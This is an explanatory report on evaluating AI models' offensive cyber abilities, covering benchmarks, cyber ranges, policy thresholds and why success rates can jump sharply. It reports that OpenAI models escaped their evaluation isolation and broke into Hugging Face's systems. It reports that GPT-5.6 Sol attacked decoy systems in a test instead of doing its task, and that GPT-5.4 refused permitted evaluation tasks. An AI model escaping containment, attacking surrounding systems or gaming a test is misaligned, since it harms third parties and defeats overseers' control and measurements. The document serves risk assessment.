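# Capability thresholds in AI hacking: why only the strongest models succeed at first, and how fast smaller models follow

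## What do tests of AI hacking ability measure?

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was the hardest such test it had built. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

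Other tests of hacking ability have shown the same pattern, with one or two of the strongest models succeeding and every weaker model scoring zero. Did the stronger models cross a real threshold, or did the tests make steady improvement look like a jump? How soon will other models, including cheap ones and ones that anybody can download, be able to do the same? In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI said such ability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American labs for long. Software makers have only until other models catch up to repair the flaws that the strongest models can find, and a delay of a few weeks rather than a year would leave them almost no time.

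### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how a network is set up, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make a system do something its owner forbids. Developing the exploit can be harder than finding the vulnerability. A programmer may notice that a program mishandles certain inputs but not know how to use that mistake to take control of the machine.

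Exploits also differ in their effects. Some only crash a program or leak a little of its memory. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A hardened system is one whose owner has added strong protections.

An attack on a real organisation takes more than finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, describes a system for scoring the difficulty of whole attack scenarios. The skills it covers also include reconnaissance, operational security (avoiding discovery), social engineering (deceiving people) and planning the whole operation. Most published scores cover only some of these skills.

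### Puzzles, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges

The oldest and cheapest tests are short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in an isolated, vulnerable system, and the model proves it got in by producing the flag. A computer can grade the answer, and evaluators can make the puzzles as easy or hard as they like.

Scores on puzzles have risen quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It is less clear what such a rise means for actual attacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes that the evaluator tells the model exactly what to look for, guidance a real attacker doesn't get, and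 that the model's training data may have included a published solution.

Exploit-writing benchmarks come closer to real software. The model typically receives a known vulnerability in a real program and has to write an exploit for it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. A perfect score leaves no room to measure improvement, and OpenAI also worried that material from the benchmark had entered the training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on this test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found two zero-days it had not been given and used them in an exploit, so the test partly measured vulnerability discovery.

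A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. The model has to move between machines, gain further access and reach a final goal, which tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill. Models can improve at different rates on ranges and puzzles. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the gains on puzzles as "continued improvement" and those on simulated attacks as "significant improvement". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. The Zero Energy range has stronger defences, and its builders planted no route for the model to find.

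Ranges usually lack defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network during the Zero Energy runs. An easily detected intruder can therefore continue to the end of a run, even if a real company might have removed it in the first hour.

In all of these tests the model works alone, so they don't measure how much it would help a human attacker. Researchers study that through controlled trials, which compare people who have AI assistance with people who have only a search engine or other existing tools.

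### What lies behind a score

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, even in a simulation, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools and keeps it on its task. The harness repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output until the model succeeds or the attempt ends. Many authors, including the AI Security Institute in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, call it a scaffold. Developers have no standard harness, so the Frontier Model Forum warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare. A higher score may come from a better model or from a better harness around the same model.

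Evaluators also set a token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens cost money, so the budget measures both effort and expense. Unless the evaluator gives credit for partial progress, a model that runs out of tokens one step from the goal scores zero, the same as a model that never found a way in. A report that a model cannot do a task therefore means only that the model did not do it with the harness and budget used in the test.

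Chance plays a part as well, because the same model may take a different path each time it tries. The institute usually repeats each task ten times per model. Suppose that a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* in any one attempt. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. At 95% confidence, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 26%. A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming that failed attempts don't alert anyone.

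Finally, evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its ability. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add automatic filters that block what the training misses. With these in place, a score of zero could mean that the model was unable to carry out the attack or that it refused to. Developers therefore often test a model before they apply safeguards, to find its maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards block. The institute disabled the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and stated that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.

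OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its own refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hacking ability increased from Sol to Astra, but the public's access to it decreased, at least by this measure.

Testing models without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber evaluation when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes the episode in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Even tests of this kind may understate a model's full ability, and the institute acknowledges that its own results may generally do so.

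### Three meanings of "smaller model"

People who ask when smaller models will catch up may mean at least three different things by "smaller model". One is a model with fewer parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how the model behaves. Such a model runs on less powerful hardware. Another is a model that costs less to use, whatever its size. A third is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By contrast, people can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and stop it.

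A model can have one of these properties without the others. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights and 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, a heavily compressed format, the parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. That is too much for an ordinary desktop computer, so a user has to own or rent data-centre hardware. A closed model can be small and very cheap, and its developer can still shut out an attacker.

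A model's price, size and openness affect the risk of attacks in different ways. Price determines how many attempts an attacker can afford, and the number of parameters determines which machines can run the model. If the weights are open, attackers can run the model without going through a company that could monitor its use or withdraw it after release. Because these properties differ, a figure for the lag (the time another class of model needs to reach a level of ability that a frontier model has already reached) means little unless the reader knows which class it covers. The AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. That estimate compares models by access, so it can't be used to predict when a model of similar ability will fit on a laptop.

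### Capability thresholds and policy thresholds

"Threshold" is ambiguous too. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which models go from almost never succeeding at some task to often succeeding. Tests can help show whether one exists. A policy threshold is a level at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. A developer can set a policy threshold anywhere, even where success rates rise smoothly, so an announcement that a model has crossed one is no evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

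OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the two policy thresholds relevant to the Astra models, High and Critical. High abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical abilities bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

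OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it externally. It must also add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it at large scale inside the company.

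A model is Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days and write working exploits of every severity for many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text called for a halt to further development until the company had specified those safeguards.

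OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it promised to "evolve" its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its first model at that level, and released it on 3 September with restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

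OpenAI's evidence for the designation was mostly about exploits. Besides the benchmark results, experts had watched Astra find unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working exploits, which is relevant to the condition about zero-days. Zero Energy, three months later, is more directly relevant to the condition about complete attacks. The institute said that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

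Other developers set different thresholds. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, accurate as of January 2026, Amazon's threshold covers models that help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new, valuable vulnerabilities. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical. Most of the companies' thresholds reflect a worry that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it will carry out whole attacks by itself.

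The Forum finds such thresholds hard to set, partly because new vulnerabilities appear, vendors fix old ones, and what counts as advanced today may be routine later. The skill attackers use to find flaws also helps defenders find and fix them. Several thresholds depend on "significant" or "meaningful" help, which nobody has defined, or on targets with "state of the art" protection, on which there is little agreement. No single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence, though it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

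## On which tests did only the strongest models succeed?

### GPT-4 in 2024

All-or-nothing results in AI hacking go back at least to February 2024. That month, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) described a test of ten language models on 15 website vulnerabilities of varying difficulty. The team ran the websites in isolation and did not tell the models which vulnerability to look for. Each model had five attempts at each vulnerability, with ten minutes per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded, because a real attacker needs to get in only once.

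GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, passed on 11 of the 15. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, passed on one, and eight open-weight models passed on none. GPT-4 was less reliable than its score suggests, since only 42.7% of its individual attempts succeeded. Its score also fell from 73% to 13%, close to that of GPT-3.5, when the researchers took away the six public documents about web attacks and the detailed instructions they had given it.

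Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same ten models on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are already public but which some users of the software have not yet fixed. All 15 were in real software, and most came from a public database. The models had five attempts at each and this time received a published description of the vulnerability. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). The other nine models exploited none, and neither did two scanning programs that security testers commonly use. Memory of published solutions cannot account for much of GPT-4's score, because 11 of the vulnerabilities became public after its training data ended, and it exploited nine of those.

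Finding a vulnerability was much harder for GPT-4 than exploiting one. Without the descriptions, its score dropped from 87% to 7%. It still identified the right vulnerability in a third of cases, but exploited only one of them. Fang and colleagues thought the contrast between GPT-4 and the other models suggested an "emergent capability", one that weaker models lack and stronger ones have, but they wanted more investigation before concluding that.

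The contrast is hard to interpret because both studies tested only one frontier model, GPT-4. Neither tested a model from Google or Anthropic, and the largest Llama model they tested had 70 billion parameters. The other models were all much weaker than GPT-4, so few were likely to score in between, at 20% or 50%. They were also bad at using tools, so their scores of zero may partly reflect trouble with a browser or a command line.

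GPT-4's work was simple by later standards. An average attempt in the April study took about 350,000 tokens and just over 20 actions, whereas the AI Security Institute (AISI) now gives models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. In AISI's testing, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

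### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a single 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The steps fall into nine milestones, from scouting the network to copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the institute's data.

The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. The model starts with access to the network, the builders left a weak route for it to find, and nobody defends the network while it works.

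In April 2026 Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. No other model finished the attack, although Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, came second with an average of 16 steps, six fewer than Mythos Preview.

Some of the failures are stronger evidence than others, because some models had more or longer runs. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the same as Mythos Preview. Four other models had only five runs at that length, and the two oldest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, never got more than 10 million tokens.

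Mythos Preview failed on the AI Security Institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment (operational technology). The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The earlier version, released under the same name, had failed that test. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The same post reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the score that only Mythos Preview had reached a month earlier. By August, according to the research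 group Epoch AI, both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the institute's simulated corporate network.

### ExploitBench

Two large tests of exploit writing appeared in May 2026. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google had already fixed all of them, and the model received the fix and a short description, so it did not have to find the vulnerability. V8 is still a difficult target. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such vulnerability, and the researchers left V8's normal protections on.

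Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead divided exploitation into 16 achievements in five tiers. A model first has to reach the faulty code and then trigger the fault. Next it has to gain some control inside V8's sandbox, the barrier that confines a webpage's code, and then gain access beyond it. The top tier ends with arbitrary code execution. A program checks each achievement automatically, using new random values each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming a success or memorising an answer.

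Nine models each had three runs at each vulnerability, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. The table shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each of the six closed models reached each stage on in at least one run. All six used the same basic harness.

| Model | Triggered the fault | Some control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution |
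|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three open-weight models also failed to achieve arbitrary code execution. Looking only at that result would hide the difference between GPT-5.5, which managed every other achievement on one vulnerability, and Haiku 4.5, which could rarely even trigger a fault.

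Lee and Brumley repeated the test with a harness that coached the models, for example by telling them when their turns were running out. Mythos Preview then achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 vulnerabilities, slightly fewer than without coaching. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) combined the two sets of runs, for a total of 21 out of 41. GPT-5.5 scored zero in both sets, but succeeded on one vulnerability when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that only one model besides Mythos Preview had succeeded, on two vulnerabilities, again with a proprietary harness.

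Mythos Preview's lead was too large for one or two extra successes to matter. It was also fairly repeatable, as the model typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the 18 vulnerabilities it exploited without coaching. The comparison still calls for some caution. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, although Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts. The other developers' models ran through their ordinary public services, where a refusal could lower a score, and the researchers later searched the transcripts for refusals.

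OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol that summer and described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. By 1 September GPT-6 Astra had its perfect score, which OpenAI repeated at the model's launch. Less than four months after every publicly available model had failed the benchmark, it could no longer be used to rank the best ones.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates how reliable it is on new vulnerabilities. The model scored 39.0% on OpenAI's replacement test, which uses more recent vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. ExploitBench material in the training data could explain the gap, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder.

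### ExploitGym

The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is much larger and shows a less abrupt threshold. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and has one two-hour attempt to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The attempt counts as a success only if the model used the intended vulnerability, not an easier one it found along the way.

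The main runs had standard protections switched off. The researchers then turned the protections on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved. The last column below shows the total number of successes that remained.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
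| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The one open-weight model in the study solved four tasks, all with protections off. Cheng and colleagues highlighted the gap between Mythos Preview's 157 successes and Opus 4.6's 15. That is a fair comparison of Anthropic's own models, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored between them, so the totals across all the models appear to decline gradually.

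The result is closer to all-or-nothing on the harder tasks. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one kernel task, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many as Mythos Preview. With the protections switched on, only three models had any successes, and one of them, GPT-5.4, had only three successes.

If exploiting any vulnerability counts as a success, Mythos Preview's score rises to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210, which nearly closes the gap between them. The weaker models also solved four tasks that neither of these two solved.

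Some low scores had little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, and in the transcripts it often gave up early after deciding that a vulnerability could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though OpenAI had switched off the automatic filters for the study. GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task when Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on.

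OpenAI's models were being tested on ExploitGym in July when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later added decoys to the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. An evaluator who records only whether a model obtained the answer could therefore mistake cheating for exploit-writing skill.

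Models still have room to improve on the benchmark. noze reports that Astra scored 42.4%, against about 17% for Mythos Preview in May. The comparison is approximate, since a different time limit or harness could change either score.

On a third test, Mythos Preview did best, but other models also succeeded. SCONE-bench tests models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, and scores them by how much they steal in simulation. Cheng and colleagues ran a year's worth of Anthropic models on 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, with eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Much of its lead came from two contracts, one that no other model exploited and one that only Opus 4.7 also exploited.

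Sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes. A list of tests on which only one or two models succeeded leaves out those on which several did equally well.

### Zero Energy

In late summer, the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models against a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the attack (Constantin, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, 2026). The clearest case is Zero Energy, from December.

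AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this range, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin. The range is meant to test whether a model can, by itself, find and exploit a route through a properly designed company network, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Last Ones could not test this because its route was planted.

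GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results show a sharp difference between successive OpenAI models, but the institute has not yet tested other developers' models on the range, so it is unknown whether any of them would have succeeded.

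GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A test that records only success or failure would not have shown this improvement. The institute also saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

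Thesis9 explains that a set-up error made the test easier by giving the models more access to the company's internal systems than intended. They had no credentials, but they started much like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The Astra results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from within, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. Nothing suggests that the error favoured Astra over Sol, so it does little to explain why Sol failed. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

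The range had automatic security controls, but it was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which made it easier to search but gave the models fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Sol was a capable model that had matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and could reliably take over the institute's earlier simulated network. It was also not far behind Astra on short tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack tasks and Sol averaged 94%. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with Sol's 85%, and they were almost equal on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. But Astra did not successfully attack any of Irregular's fully hardened targets.

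### How long each lead lasted

On the tests where later models have had time to catch up, the leader kept its lead for only weeks or months. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones about a month after the institute published it. On ExploitBench, OpenAI matched the leader during the summer and reached a perfect score by September. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, and the next version solved it in May. In the first two cases, the model that caught up came from a rival developer.

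These intervals measure the time between published results, not the time between two models gaining an ability. GPT-5.5 may have been able to complete The Last Ones for some time before the institute reported it. All the models that caught up were closed frontier models, and open-weight models have a separate and slower record. The 2024 studies provide no interval because neither paper tested later models, and Zero Energy is too recent to provide one.

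Models that had just caught up on one test often failed on the next. In May, GPT-5.5 could complete The Last Ones but scored zero on ExploitBench with the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both tests but failed every run of Zero Energy.

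## Can steady improvement look like a sudden threshold?

### How small gains multiply

A model can get slightly better at every step of an attack and, as a result, go from almost never finishing the attack to usually finishing it. Suppose that an attack has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and that the model succeeds at each one with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. It gets through the first two steps with probability *p* × *p*, through the first three with probability *p*^3, and through the whole attack with probability

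*P* = *p*^*n*

The Last Ones has 32 steps. For an attack of that length, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | about 1,260 |
| 90% | 3% | 29 |
| 95% | 19% | 5 |
| 98% | 52% | 2 |
| 99% | 72% | 1.4 |

A pass-or-fail test would barely show the improvement from an 80% to a 90% success rate per step. A model at 90% would still fail all ten runs about 70% of the time. Raising the rate to 99% would make it succeed in most runs.

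In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a given probability *s*: ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its chance of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of success, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps. A model at 99.9% can manage about 693, although the two would differ by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

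The team then gave models a task that required almost no skill. Each model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for much longer. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

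Something similar may be behind the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. A model with a 94% chance of success on each task would complete a chain of 32 tasks only 14% of the time. Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, so this calculation doesn't explain why Sol failed there, but it shows that a small gap on short tasks can accompany a very large one on long attacks.

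### What the formula leaves out

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty. If a model is nearly certain to complete 31 of 32 steps but has only a 5% chance on the other, the whole attack can't succeed more than about 5% of the time, however much the model improves on the easy steps. The attack's success rate then depends on one skill, and a sudden rise in completed attacks would mean a sudden rise in that skill.

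Steps also aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the network may fail at many steps for the same reason. When failures cluster this way, complete successes are more common than *p*^*n* predicts. In the extreme case, where every run goes entirely right or entirely wrong, the whole attack succeeds as often as a single step.

A model can often retry a failed step. With *r* independent tries, its chance of passing a step rises from *q* to 1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*. With five tries at each of 32 steps, a model that succeeds on 40% of single tries would finish 8% of its attacks, and one that succeeds on 60% would finish 72%. Retries therefore lower the skill a model needs, but completions still rise steeply as skill improves. The calculation assumes that failed tries have no consequences, which is roughly true on ranges where, as the AI Security Institute notes, models are not penalized for setting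 off alerts.

Finally, *p* may change as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate at later steps, partly because they were reading their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in a model's record of its previous answers, the model made more new errors. Larger models also did this, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, mostly did not.

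Researchers have debated the same point using time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a stated probability. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is *p*^*n* in continuous form, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

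In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that, for every model in the data, the failure rate appeared to fall as tasks went on. If so, models would do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the simple formula predicts.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 70%. If it had that same 70% chance each hour on every task, it would succeed on 24% of four-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the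 easier half. The failure rate seems to decline over time even though it is constant within every task.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of material in the prompt. A success rate measured on short, separate tasks may therefore be too high to use in the formula for a long attack.

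### The log-odds scale

A single task with no separate steps can produce the same pattern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates AI models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI's joint report with the British institute, uses this scale. The method resembles one that exam designers use to place candidates and questions on a common scale.

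The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, or *P*/(1 − *P*). A gain of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400). A model with a 1% success rate has odds of 1 to 99. A gain of 400 points raises its odds to 10 to 99, a success rate of 9%. The next 400 points raise the success rate to 50%, and the 400 after that raise it to 91%.

By this measure, each model improves on the last by the same amount. If each were run ten times, the model at 1% would have a 90% chance of never succeeding and the model at 9% would have a 38% chance, while the model at 50% would almost always succeed at least once. An evaluator could therefore easily record 0, 0 and 5 successes and conclude that the third model had crossed a threshold.

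Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost one over a small part of that improvement.

The scale isn't proof that hacking ability grows smoothly, because it is based on the assumption that one number describes a model's ability on every task. If escaping a browser's sandbox needs a skill that simpler tasks don't, a model could gain hundreds of points on the simpler tasks and still never escape.

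### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

The Last Ones can be used to check this, because evaluators recorded how far each run got as well as whether it finished. The first two columns of figures below come from the AI Security Institute's April report and the joint assessment with CAISI. The last column gives the calculated number of runs out of ten that would finish if every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, using the value of *p* that would produce the observed average under those assumptions.

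| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions | Completions expected with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2 to 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 4 to 5 of 10 |
| Best US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Models that complete more steps on average also finish more often, and none finishes far more often than you would expect from its average. Improvement therefore seems gradual. The first Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6, but not by enough to put it in a separate category.

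In every row, the models finished less often than the equal-steps calculation predicts. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from any one row, but the shortfall is consistent. Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, or runs may have reached the token limit partway through. The second explanation has some support, since the institute found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew.

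The steady improvement also began well before April 2026. In an earlier comparison of seven models, AISI gave each one 10 million tokens, a tenth of the later limit. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before. The best single run at any token limit reached step 22. Counting only full completions would have shown eighteen months of zeros and then an apparent breakthrough.

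### Gaps that remain with partial credit

ExploitBench awards partial credit for 16 separate achievements, or rungs, but its results still drop sharply between some of them. Partial credit therefore doesn't always make a sudden threshold look like steady improvement.

Success drops most sharply at V8's sandbox. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together gained some control inside the sandbox 51 times, counting each vulnerability once per model, and escaped it twice. Mythos Preview gained control inside it on 35 vulnerabilities and escaped on 21 of them. Cheng and colleagues call this escape a "capability cliff". Weaker models stopped at earlier stages. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, triggered the fault in 16 vulnerabilities but never gained control inside the sandbox.

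The log-odds scale gives a rough way to judge how steep the drop is. If the four models had trailed Mythos Preview by the same odds ratio beyond the sandbox as inside it, they would have got beyond it about 12 times in total, six times as often as they did. The calculation is crude because all the counts come from the same 41 vulnerabilities, but a uniform lead in ability does not explain the result very well.

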